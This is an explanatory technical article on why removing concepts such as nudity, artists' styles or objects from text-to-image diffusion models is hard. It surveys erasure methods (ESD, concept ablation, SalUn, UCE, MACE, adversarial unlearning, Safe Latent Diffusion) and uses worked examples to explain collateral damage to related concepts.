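# Why removing a concept from an image model is hard: entangled knowledge, related categories and the limits of machine unlearning

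## How text-to-image models work and what removing a concept means

Text-to-image models generate pictures from written descriptions. Concept removal is the attempt to stop such a model from producing one kind of content while keeping its ability to produce everything else. Researchers also call it concept erasure or unlearning. The unwanted content may be an object, an artist's style, a particular person or a state such as nudity. The motives include copyright, privacy and safety, as well as legal pressure such as the European Union's ban on AI "nudification" systems.

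A developer might want a model that cannot draw nudity but still draws people, swimmers and classical sculpture. Nudity is the target, and the others are its neighbours, distinct concepts close to it in meaning or appearance. The attempt can fail through leakage, where nudity still turns up, or through collateral damage, where the model gets worse at drawing the neighbours. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) documented such damage in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*. When they gave the prompt "A person" to models from which published methods had removed nudity, the models often failed to draw a person at all. Similarly, some models stopped drawing stars after Van Gogh's style was removed, and fresh water after the tench, a fish, was removed. The usual quality scores miss these losses because they measure overall image quality and the general match between picture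 and prompt.

### From prompt to picture

Much of the research on removal uses Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) and has three parts: a text encoder, an autoencoder and a denoising network.

The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Stable Diffusion uses the pretrained text encoder from CLIP, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023). OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers who train a new model of this type usually freeze the text encoder and the autoencoder and train only the denoising network.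 Some of the association between "nude" and "person" may therefore exist before the denoising network is trained.

The autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. The model works only on latents during generation, which greatly reduces computation.

The denoising network does the drawing. Its training follows a recipe from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*: take a training image, mix in random noise, and have the network work out what the noise was. With $z_0$ for the clean latent, $\epsilon$ for the noise and $t$ for the step, the noisy version is

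$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so that by the last step (Ho and colleagues used 1,000) almost nothing of the image is left. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$. Training adjusts its parameters to make the squared error of its guess small on average:

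$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right].$$

Under the theory behind the method, the steps would have unequal weights. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights and got much better pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the FID score, which measures distance from real images, fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in the image, subtracts a scaled part of that prediction, and repeats. Layout and large shapes form in the early steps, and fine detail forms in the late ones.

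The prediction that minimizes a squared error is the average. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook account, states that the ideal prediction for a diffusion model is therefore the expected noise given the noisy image. When a caption is added, the ideal becomes an average over all the training images that fit both the noisy image and the caption. The loss does not separate the part of an image that a word names from whatever else tends to appear beside it.

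Words reach the picture through cross-attention layers. Each position in the latent supplies a query vector, and each word of the prompt supplies a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, with vectors of length $d$, they combine as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The softmax turns the matches between one position's query and all the keys into weights that sum to one, and the position receives a mix of the values in those proportions. The weights for each word also form a map of the regions it influences. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) includes such maps for the words "bear" and "bird" in a single generated scene. These layers are an obvious place to start when removing a concept, since a word's meaning enters the image through the keys and values.

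The last ingredient is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced to make pictures follow their conditions more closely. During training they discard the condition at random for some examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt $c$ and with an empty one, $\varnothing$. At generation time they combine the two predictions:

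$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big].$$

At $w = 0$ this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. A larger $w$ pushes the result further from what the model would draw with no prompt, and Ho and Salimans found that this improves individual images but reduces variety. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) writes the same mixture with a single weight $\gamma = 1 + w$; at $\gamma = 0$ the model ignores the prompt. Several removal methods treat the difference in square brackets as the direction in which a concept pulls the picture. It contains everything that distinguishes images with that caption from images in general, including their usual background.

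*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading models are now diffusion transformers trained by flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of travel between noise and image rather than the noise itself. Some of these models keep cross-attention, while others join the words and image patches into one sequence and let every element attend to every other. The text encoders have also changed, from CLIP to the language model T5 and then to larger language models.

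Removal methods developed on older models do not automatically work on newer ones. *GEM* (2026), which tests removal on the newer models FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, left out two well-known methods because they or their published code did not work there. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that the T5 text encoder makes the usual similarity measures a poorer guide to which concepts are unrelated to the target, because it encodes whole sentences rather than single words. Results from Stable Diffusion 1 are therefore only indirect evidence about FLUX.

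### Why models learn concepts in bundles

An image generated from the prompt "a duck" almost always includes water, and one of a polar bear includes snow. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik et al., 2025) collects such cases and uses attention maps to trace their source. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" acts on both the wolf's mouth and the moon, and the word "dragon" acts on flames that the prompt doesn't mention. A prompt for a butterfly in a bee's hive often produces a butterfly on a flower, and a prompt for a woman writing with a dart produces a woman writing with a pen.

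The averaging described above helps explain these bundles. If most pictures captioned "duck" contain water, predicting water lowers the error on most of them, whether or not the caption mentions it. Longer captions might weaken this association by naming the water separately. Zeng and colleagues, for example, had a vision-language model write a full paragraph for each of 168 million images. But Huberman and colleagues still found bundles in FLUX.1 [dev], the fairly recent model they mainly used. Its makers have not disclosed their training data, so outsiders can't check how much the captions contributed.

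A cleaner test needs data in which the true relation between two attributes is known. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) used coloured handwritten digits, with digit and colour independent of each other. They trained one model on data with every pairing equally common, a second with some pairings rarer than others, and a third with some pairings missing. They then generated images by adding the model's separate predictions for, say, "4" and "cyan", which works only if the model has learned the two independently. Digit and colour were both correct 98.15% of the time with equal pairings, 86.10% with unequal ones and 7.40% with missing ones. When they requested the pair directly, the first two models were right 99.98% of the time. The model trained on unequal pairings could therefore draw every combination, but it had still learned a dependence between digit and colour that existed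 only in its training sample. The images were simple and the models small, but the mechanism does not depend on size.

Nudity is hard to remove because a picture of a nude almost always shows a person, skin and a body in some pose, so what the model has learned about "nude" includes much of what it has learned about "person". Researchers call this overlap between internal representations entanglement, and have proved that it forces a trade-off between removing one concept and keeping the other. Kim and colleagues suspect that CLIP is partly responsible, because it places concepts that occur together in overlapping regions of its vector space, but they do not test this separately.

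Because concepts are bundled together, removing nudity from a model may also remove "person". But the model can still recombine the concepts it keeps, and Creţu and colleagues stress that these may include concepts that appeared only separately in its training data. A model that keeps people, skin and marble statues therefore has most of what it could combine to generate a nude again.

### What "forget" can mean

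"Removal" can refer to at least three goals. The most modest is output suppression, where the target no longer appears in the pictures. A stricter goal is the absence of internal traces, where someone who examines the model's parameters or activations (the numbers the network computes while handling a prompt) finds no representation of the target. A third is data removal, where the model behaves as if it had never seen certain training images.

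Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that researchers and policymakers keep confusing suppression with removal. A model can stop showing something that its parameters still encode. It can also produce a character when the original drawings were left out of its training data. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set held no unlicensed copies of Disney's Mickey Mouse drawings, yet the model produces a recognisable Mickey, apparently because people had shared their own photographs of him from places like Disney World. Deleting a set of works therefore doesn't necessarily delete the character they depict.

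One can test suppression by generating pictures and checking them for the target. This only estimates how often the target appears, since nobody can try every prompt with every starting noise, as Creţu and colleagues note. If each attempt independently shows the target with probability $r$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$. A model that shows the target in 1% of attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of showing it at least once in 100 attempts. Internal traces of the concept are even harder to rule out, because a probe detects only the kind of trace it was built to detect.

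### Retraining from scratch as the standard

The idea of data removal is older than image generators. Cao and Yang named the field in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They were concerned with recommendation engines and malware detectors, and with requests to forget specific data, such as a customer's purchase history, a poisoned training sample, or the searches a friend made on a borrowed laptop. They wrote that after such a request, a system should run "as if the data had never existed", and they proposed to judge unlearning by its completeness and speed.

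Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data is guaranteed to remove its influence completely, but it is slow. Cao and Yang report that retraining one malware detector to forget a single sample took more than a day, while their own method took less than a second. They rewrote the learning algorithm so that it used the data only through a small number of sums, then subtracted the unwanted sample's share from each. Bogen and colleagues explain that this kind of exact removal isn't practical for existing large generative models, because it generally requires a special training procedure from the start, which those models did not have, and costs too much at this scale anyway. Researchers still judge faster methods against retraining, which the literature calls the "gold standard".

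The retraining standard makes sense for a list of data points, because the list determines which images stay and therefore what the retrained model should be, apart from the randomness of training. A concept doesn't come with such a list. Creţu and colleagues define a concept formally as a property together with a function that labels each image true or false according to whether it depicts something with that property. Removing the concept would then mean retraining on the images labelled false, and the difficulty lies in specifying the labelling function. Their concern is child sexual abuse material, and they chose to filter out children rather than "sexually explicit conduct" partly because the latter is so hard to delimit.

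Bogen and colleagues work through the same problem with Spiderman. Deleting every copyrighted image of the character that can be found would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything that might contribute to the model's depiction of him would remove comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. Nudity raises the same problem, because someone has to decide whether Michelangelo's David, an anatomical drawing and a bather seen from behind each count. Each set of decisions produces a different retrained model, so a removal method has no single model to match.

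The retraining standard also doesn't require a model to keep drawing related concepts well. If a model retrained without any nudes would draw classical statues badly, because so many of the statues in the original training data were nude, then a model that draws them just as badly after concept removal meets the standard. The developer in the opening case wants good statues and no nudes, and it is not obvious that any training set would produce exactly that. In practice, most evaluations of concept removal instead measure how often the target concept appears in the model's outputs and how well the model still draws other things.

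### Changing the model or filtering around it

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. An input filter refuses certain prompts, and an output filter checks the finished image and withholds it if it shows the target concept. Bogen and colleagues count both as output suppression and doubt that either should be called "unlearning".

A filter has an advantage for neighbouring concepts because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If the target is nudity, for example, the model can still draw people as well as before, and each of the filter's mistakes affects only one picture, such as a statue it wrongly blocks or a nude it misses. Changing the parameters can spoil every picture of a person at once. But a filter has to recognise the target, which it most likely learned to do from examples, so the system as a whole still contains knowledge of the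 concept even if the image model has none.

Who runs the model largely determines which approach is adequate. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can pass every request through its filters. Users of an open-weight model run the code themselves and can leave the filter out. Fan and colleagues observe that users easily bypass the safety checker supplied with Diffusers, a popular software library for running these models. Only a change to the parameters is built into the model file that users download.

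That change is vulnerable too, because anyone who has the parameters can keep training them. Users of a closed model can mostly only write prompts, although some companies sell fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). Creţu and colleagues therefore set different standards for closed and open-weight models. They consider a closed model secure if a determined user would need a very large number of attempts to get the unwanted image. For an open-weight model, restoring the ability should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch.

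## Methods that change the model's weights

Most published removal methods change some of a finished model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. They differ mainly in which weights they change and in what the model should draw instead of the target. Two influential methods, Erased Stable Diffusion and concept ablation, appeared in March 2023. Researchers still use both for comparison, as in *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept removal.

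### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, presented Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs the target's name but no training images. The aim is to make an image less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the target $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

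Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones and $\eta$ for the strength of the removal. Bayes' rule expresses $P(c \mid x)$ through the model's own probabilities for the image with and without the prompt, so the method doesn't need a separate classifier. A diffusion model never outputs these probabilities, but its noise predictions indicate the direction in which they rise or fall. In terms of noise predictions, the aim becomes

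$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)\big].$$

Classifier-free guidance adds the difference in square brackets, and ESD subtracts it.

Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one adjustable. If the target is "horse", the adjustable copy first produces a partly denoised image from that word. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this image twice, once with the word and once with an empty prompt. The program combines these two predictions as in the formula and adjusts the adjustable copy to bring its prediction for "horse" closer to the result. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps per concept, using one image per step.

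Suppose a latent has only two numbers. The frozen model predicts (1.0, 0.5) without a prompt and (1.4, 0.9) for "horse", a difference of (0.4, 0.4). With $\eta = 1$, the new model should predict (1.0, 0.5) − (0.4, 0.4) = (0.6, 0.1) for "horse". This differs from the unconditional prediction by the same amount as before, but in the opposite direction. Guidance then amplifies the reversal. At a guidance weight of $w = 1$, the original model would use (1.8, 1.3) for this step, while the new one uses (0.2, −0.3), provided its unconditional prediction has stayed the same.

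The formula specifies what to avoid but not what to draw instead. Since the difference for "horse" also includes the field and the four legs, the model learns to avoid these too when the prompt contains the word. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a consequence of this when ESD was used to remove celebrities. Prompts with a removed name produced fewer pictures with a face, and the results were often unpredictable.

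The objective also has no term that protects other prompts, so nothing counteracts the change to "donkey", which occurs only because it shares weights with "horse". A larger $\eta$ makes this side effect worse. Gandikota and colleagues removed nudity at three values of $\eta$ and then used each model to generate images of ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on the objects from 7% to 34%.

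The effect of erasing a concept also depends on which layers are changed. Gandikota and colleagues compared two generated pictures of a car, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the word was in the prompt, while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, contributed in both pictures. They therefore offer two versions of the method. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits artists' names. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity, which often appears in pictures whose prompts don't mention it. But when they used ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style, other painters' styles also lost some of their features, which hardly happened with ESD-x.

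Sometimes ESD removes only the most distinctive part of a concept. When it was used to remove "church", some buildings lost their crosses but were still churches, and when it was used to remove "parachute", the parachutes lost only their ribs.

### Concept ablation

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues replace the target concept with an anchor chosen by the user, usually a broader category. When prompted for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, the model generates an ordinary cat, and when prompted for a Van Gogh, it generates a painting in no particular style.

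They first had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 pictures from them. They then made a second version of each prompt with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". Training shows the model a noisy version of one of the pictures and brings its prediction for the second prompt closer to its prediction for the first. With $a$ for the anchor prompt and $c$ for the target prompt, the loss is

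$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, a)\big) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \rVert\,\right],$$

where $w_t$ weights the steps and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed. Without it, the model could also satisfy the loss by making ordinary cats grumpier. Kumari and colleagues add the usual diffusion loss on the anchor's own pictures, because the phrase "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and training on one could damage the other.

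They also tried a simpler variant, which pairs captions about Grumpy Cat with pictures of random cats and trains on them normally. It learned more slowly and did worse on two of the four characters, the fish Nemo and the robot R2D2. A cruder baseline maximized the model's error on pictures of the target. This gradually turned the generated pictures into noise and damaged related concepts, such as BB8, another *Star Wars* robot, when the target was R2D2.

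An anchor can make the required change much smaller. In the two-number example, ESD moves the prediction for "horse" from (1.4, 0.9) to (0.6, 0.1), a distance of about 1.13. If "animal" gave (1.3, 0.8), steering "horse" there would move it by only 0.14. The features horses share with other animals could then stay where they are. But a near anchor leaves more of the target in place, and someone has to decide which features may remain. For a nude, "a person" would be a very different anchor from an empty prompt.

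Kumari and colleagues tested their method on particular characters, styles and memorized images, and it took about five minutes per concept. It seems to work less well on whole categories. Lu and colleagues applied it to ten classes, such as airplanes and birds, and a classifier still recognized the supposedly removed class in 98.3% of pictures, compared with 98.6% for the original model. They ran this test to promote their own method, but they say they used the recommended settings for the other methods.

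Concept ablation also acts on the prompts used in training. After Kumari and colleagues removed "Van Gogh", the model could still generate *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave the painting's title, so they had to remove the title separately. The model's imitation of Monet's style, which they wanted to keep, sometimes got slightly worse.

Later methods have refined the choice of anchor. *SuMa* (2025) represents the target concept by a subspace, a set of directions that together capture it, and maps that subspace onto the subspace of a similar but distinct reference concept. For example, it maps "garbage truck" to "semi-trailer truck".

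### SalUn

Another way to limit the damage is to leave most of the model unchanged. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, October 2023) selects the weights that matter most for the target and trains only those. Several earlier machine unlearning methods, developed for image classifiers, had failed when used to make a small image generator forget airplanes. Reversing the training on airplanes, or training with wrong labels, also damaged the other classes. After further training on everything except airplanes, the generator could still draw them. The generator was small enough to retrain from scratch without airplanes, and the retrained model drew unrelated things for "airplane" while drawing the other classes well.

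SalUn starts by measuring how strongly the diffusion loss on the target's images responds to each weight. It then builds a mask $m$ with a 1 for every weight whose response reaches a threshold $\gamma$ and a 0 for the rest:

$$m = \mathbb{1}\big(\,|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{target}}(\theta^*)| \ge \gamma\,\big), \qquad \theta = \theta^* + m \odot \Delta\theta .$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so training can change a weight only where the mask is 1. Fan and colleagues usually set the threshold at the median, which selects half of the weights. Training makes the prediction for the target match the prediction for another concept, and adds the ordinary diffusion loss on the remaining data to keep the rest of the model working. When Fan and colleagues replaced the mask with a random one of the same kind, the generator produced some pure noise and drew several of the other classes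 badly, so the selection helps.

But the mask doesn't separate horses from related categories. A weight with a large response matters for horses, but it may matter just as much for donkeys. Half of a network can also hold a lot of shared knowledge. The damage to donkeys then depends on the second term of the loss, and therefore on whether the remaining data contain enough donkeys.

On ten object classes in Stable Diffusion, Fan and colleagues report that the target remained in an average of 0.2% of pictures after SalUn and 0.6% after ESD. In the ESD paper, a classifier still found the target in 12.6% of pictures for the same ten classes. The two groups evidently ran ESD differently, so small differences between methods in such tables don't mean much.

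Fan and colleagues also tested Forget-Me-Not (2023), which removed the target from only 42.5% of pictures. *EMMA* explains that this method drives the image's attention to the target's word towards zero and needs no replacement concept. TRUST (2026) continues the idea of training only selected weights. According to *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026), it fine-tunes only the neurons associated with the target.

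### Closed-form editing

ESD, concept ablation and SalUn adjust the weights through many small training steps, whereas closed-form methods calculate the new weights directly. The best-known closed-form method is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues presented in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (August 2023). UCE changes only the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn a word's vector into its key and its value.

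The user provides a list $E$ of concepts to edit, with a destination $c_i^*$ for each concept $c_i$, and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. UCE then looks for a matrix $W$ that treats each target as the old matrix treated its destination, and treats the preserved concepts as before. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the objective with adjustable weights:

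$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert W - W^{\text{old}} \rVert_F^2 .$$

The last term penalizes any change to the matrix at all. As *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out, it also guarantees that the solution exists. Because every term is a squared error and $W$ enters linearly, one can set the derivative to zero and solve:

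$$W = W^{\text{old}} \Big( \sum_{E} c_i^* c_i^{\top} + \lambda_1 \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top} + \lambda_2 I \Big) \Big( \sum_{E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \lambda_1 \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top} + \lambda_2 I \Big)^{-1} .$$

If every destination equals its target, the two brackets cancel, leaving the old matrix unchanged. The calculation takes less than a minute.

The replacement prompt again determines what disappears along with the target. Gandikota and colleagues map an artist's name to "art" but map "nudity" to an empty prompt. Gong and colleagues found that a model edited in this way responds to "nudity" with landscapes and other unrelated pictures, so the person disappears along with the nudity, at least for that word.

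UCE builds on TIME, an earlier method for changing a model's default assumptions, such as the colour of roses. TIME had no list of concepts to preserve, only a general penalty on changing the matrix. According to Gandikota and colleagues, using TIME to make doctors female might therefore make teachers female too. To test UCE's list, they took 1,000 artists, removed some and preserved the rest. The FID score on ordinary captions (lower is better) was 14.5 for the original model, 15.1 with 100 artists removed and 72.4 with 500 removed.

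UCE seems to maintain image quality better when it is given a longer list of concepts to preserve. Gandikota and colleagues used it to remove 100 artists with little loss while preserving 900. When Lu and colleagues removed 100 artists while preserving only 100 others, UCE's FID was 77.7. The artists and other details differed between the two experiments, so this is not a clean comparison. Lu and colleagues also found that UCE's image quality collapsed when they removed more than ten celebrities while preserving only 100.

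Closed-form methods carry over to some newer models but not all. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works in any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, which excludes newer models without them. The same paper describes LocoEdit (2024), which edits only the layers and attention heads most responsible for the target. *Empty SPACE* restricts the edit further by repeating the closed-form update until the matrix is sparse, with many zeros.

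### Why neighbours move

Since UCE changes a matrix, linear algebra can show how an edit affects unintended concepts. As an illustration with invented numbers, let $h$ and $k$ be the embeddings of "horse" and "donkey", each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The edit should shift the output for "horse" by some vector $d$.

The smallest change to the matrix that does this, measured by the square root of its summed squared entries, is $\Delta W = d\,h^{\top}$. Its size is $|d|$. Applied to "donkey", it gives

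$$\Delta W\,k = d\,(h^{\top}k) = 0.8\,d ,$$

so the donkey moves 80% as far as the horse, in the same direction. Fine-tuning has the same tendency. Plain gradient descent on a single linear layer that sees only the horse embedding arrives at exactly this edit, because each of its updates is some vector times $h^{\top}$.

One can hold the donkey fixed by adding the condition $\Delta W\,k = 0$. The smallest edit that meets both conditions is

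$$\Delta W = d\,u^{\top}, \qquad u = \frac{h - 0.8\,k}{1 - 0.8^2} ,$$

and its size is $|d|/\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2}$, or about $1.67\,|d|$. The edit now relies on the part of "horse" that "donkey" lacks. Since that part is small, the matrix has to amplify it to shift the horse by the full amount. Any other concept that contains the same part gets the amplified shift too.

| Concept | Cosine with horse | Cosine with donkey | Shift from the smallest edit | Shift with donkey held fixed |
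|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 *d* | 1.00 *d* |
| Donkey | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 *d* | 0 |
| Mule | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 *d* | 0.44 *d* |
| Jockey | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 *d* | 1.17 *d* |

Protecting the donkey partly protects the mule, which resembles it. The jockey, which shares something with horses but little with donkeys, moves more than twice as far as before and even further than the horse. Adding "jockey" to the list would fix that, but it would require a still larger edit, and some other unlisted concept would move instead. The required edit also grows steeply with the similarity between target and neighbour. At a cosine of 0.95, it has to be 3.2 times as large as $|d|$, and at 0.99 about 7 times.

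Editing a real model can do less damage than in this example. UCE penalizes changes to the preserved concepts but doesn't forbid them, so its edit can be a compromise between erasure and preservation. Later layers may dampen or amplify a small shift. A nearby anchor also makes $d$ shorter, which reduces every entry in the table. Still, the example shows why a preservation list can work well for the concepts on it and fail for others. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier removal methods, which is that they usually encourage preservation through an extra term in the loss rather than enforce it through the structure of the edit.

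### MACE

Removing many concepts is harder than removing one because each edit can interfere with the others. Lu and colleagues designed MACE (March 2024) to remove up to 100 concepts at once by combining closed-form editing with fine-tuning.

MACE's first stage changes how the model processes the words around the target. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a photo of an airplane", the vectors for the other words also carry traces of the airplane. Lu and colleagues showed that a model could generate a puppy from such traces alone. MACE edits the cross-attention matrices so that the surrounding words produce the keys and values they would in "a photo of the sky". This stage doesn't change the keys and values of "airplane" itself.

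The second stage trains a separate LoRA, a small add-on to the model, for each target. A LoRA represents a change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones, so there are few numbers to train. The original model generates eight images of each target, and a segmentation program marks the object in them. Training then reduces the attention from the marked region to the target's name.

This training concentrates on the later steps of generation to protect related concepts. Portraits of the actors Paul Walker and Paul Wesley both begin as a vague face, and the identity emerges only later, so a change to the early steps would affect both actors. Lu and colleagues say that focusing on the later steps helps most when many of the concepts being removed share names with concepts to be kept, and only a little otherwise.

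The last stage merges all the add-ons into one set of weights. Averaging them makes them interfere, so MACE solves another least-squares problem to find a merged matrix that reproduces, as closely as possible, each add-on's output for its own target and the original output for a sample of other text. Lu and colleagues tested these methods by removing 100 celebrities and keeping 100 others. With averaging and no emphasis on late steps, a recognition program identified the kept celebrities in only 32% of their pictures. The better merging raised this to 62%, and adding the emphasis on late steps raised it to 85%, compared with 94% in the original model. In the final version, the program still recognized the removed celebrities 4% of the time.

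MACE got worse at removing target concepts while keeping others as the number of targets grew from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues expect this to be a problem when removing thousands. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* adds that training one add-on per concept takes a lot of computation, and that MACE doesn't apply to autoregressive image models, which generate a picture piece by piece, because it depends on a diffusion model's denoising steps.

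### Training against what slips through

All these methods define the target mainly by its name or by prompts that contain it. Other inputs, such as the title of Van Gogh's painting, may still produce it. In late 2023, researchers began searching for such inputs during removal and training against them. *Receler*, an early example by Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), adds a small module that learns to block the target even for prompts that an optimizer has found.

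Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure (RECE, July 2024) applies the idea to UCE. After UCE's edit, the word "nudity" produces harmless keys and values, but a different input vector can still make the cross-attention matrices produce something close to the old ones. Gong and colleagues calculate such a vector, remove it in the same way as the original word, and repeat both steps a few times. Both steps have closed-form solutions, so the whole process takes about three seconds.

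Their first attempt made the model much worse at drawing unrelated things, because the vectors they had found did not correspond to any ordinary word and removing them changed the matrices too much. They solved this by favouring short vectors, since an edit aimed at a vector of length zero changes nothing. If this preference is too strong, the search finds vectors that hardly represent the target, and if it is too weak, the removal damages the rest of the model.

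AdvUnlearn, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (May 2024), extends the approach to fine-tuning. They describe it as a game between an attacker and a defender, an idea taken from work on image classifiers. The attacker searches for an altered prompt that still makes the current model produce the target. The defender then applies ESD's objective to that prompt, and the two steps alternate.

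The simplest version of this made the model more robust but its pictures worse. In a test with nudity, the attacker's success rate fell from 73% with ordinary ESD to 43%, while FID on ordinary prompts rose from 18.2 to 26.5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ESD is partly to blame, because it has no term for preserving quality and the extra training puts more pressure on the model. They added one, computed on a "retain set" of other prompts $\tilde c$:

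$$L = L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c_{\text{adv}}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tilde c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \tilde c) \rVert^2 \,\right],$$

where $c_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's latest prompt and $\gamma$ sets the importance of keeping the old behaviour. They also found that training the text encoder worked better than training the denoising network, both for blocking the target and for keeping image quality. One can then plug the altered encoder into other diffusion models. But every prompt passes through the text encoder, so the method depends heavily on how well the retain set covers the target's neighbours.

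STEREO, which Srivatsan and colleagues published in 2025, also searches for inputs that bring the target concept back and trains the model to resist them. *SuMa* reports that STEREO withstood an attack that defeated several other methods, but that it reduced image quality somewhat.

The horse and donkey example suggests why such training damages neighbours. The smallest edit for "horse" acts only on the part of "donkey" that lies along the horse embedding, which is $0.8^2$, or 64%, of its squared length. Suppose the search finds a second input that still produces horses, at right angles to the first and with a cosine of 0.4 to "donkey". An edit that covers both inputs can act on $0.8^2 + 0.4^2$, or 80%, of that squared length. Further inputs can increase this share but never reduce it. Useful inputs are also likely to describe a horse without naming it, through features such as hooves, a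 mane or a field, which donkeys share. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, STEREO almost stopped indirect prompts from producing horses and other targets, but it also cut the generation of neighbours by more than 75%.

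## Methods that act during generation or protect related concepts

Some methods try to avoid damaging other concepts by leaving the model's weights unchanged and intervening each time it generates a picture. Others change the weights but try to spare related concepts, for example by choosing a better anchor or training fewer weights.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds a term to classifier-free guidance that steers the picture away from the target. At each step the model predicts the noise three times: with the user's prompt $p$, with an empty prompt, and with a text $S$ that describes the target. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) combines the predictions as

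$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s_g\Big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) - \mu \odot \big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big)\Big],$$

where $s_g$ is the guidance weight and $\mu$ holds a separate weight, from 0 to 1, for each number in the latent. ESD trains the model to subtract the same difference between target and empty prompt, but SLD subtracts it only for the current picture and only in some places. The weight is zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the target's by a small threshold. Elsewhere it equals the gap between the two predictions, multiplied by a large constant and capped at 1.

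Suppose a latent has two numbers, and the model predicts (1.0, 0.5) for the empty prompt, (1.2, 0.9) for "a swimmer" and (1.4, 0.6) for "nudity". The first number for "a swimmer" is below the first for "nudity", so $\mu$ is 1 there. The second is well above its counterpart, so $\mu$ is 0 there. Ordinary guidance would push the picture by a multiple of (0.2, 0.4), and SLD pushes it by the same multiple of (−0.2, 0.4).

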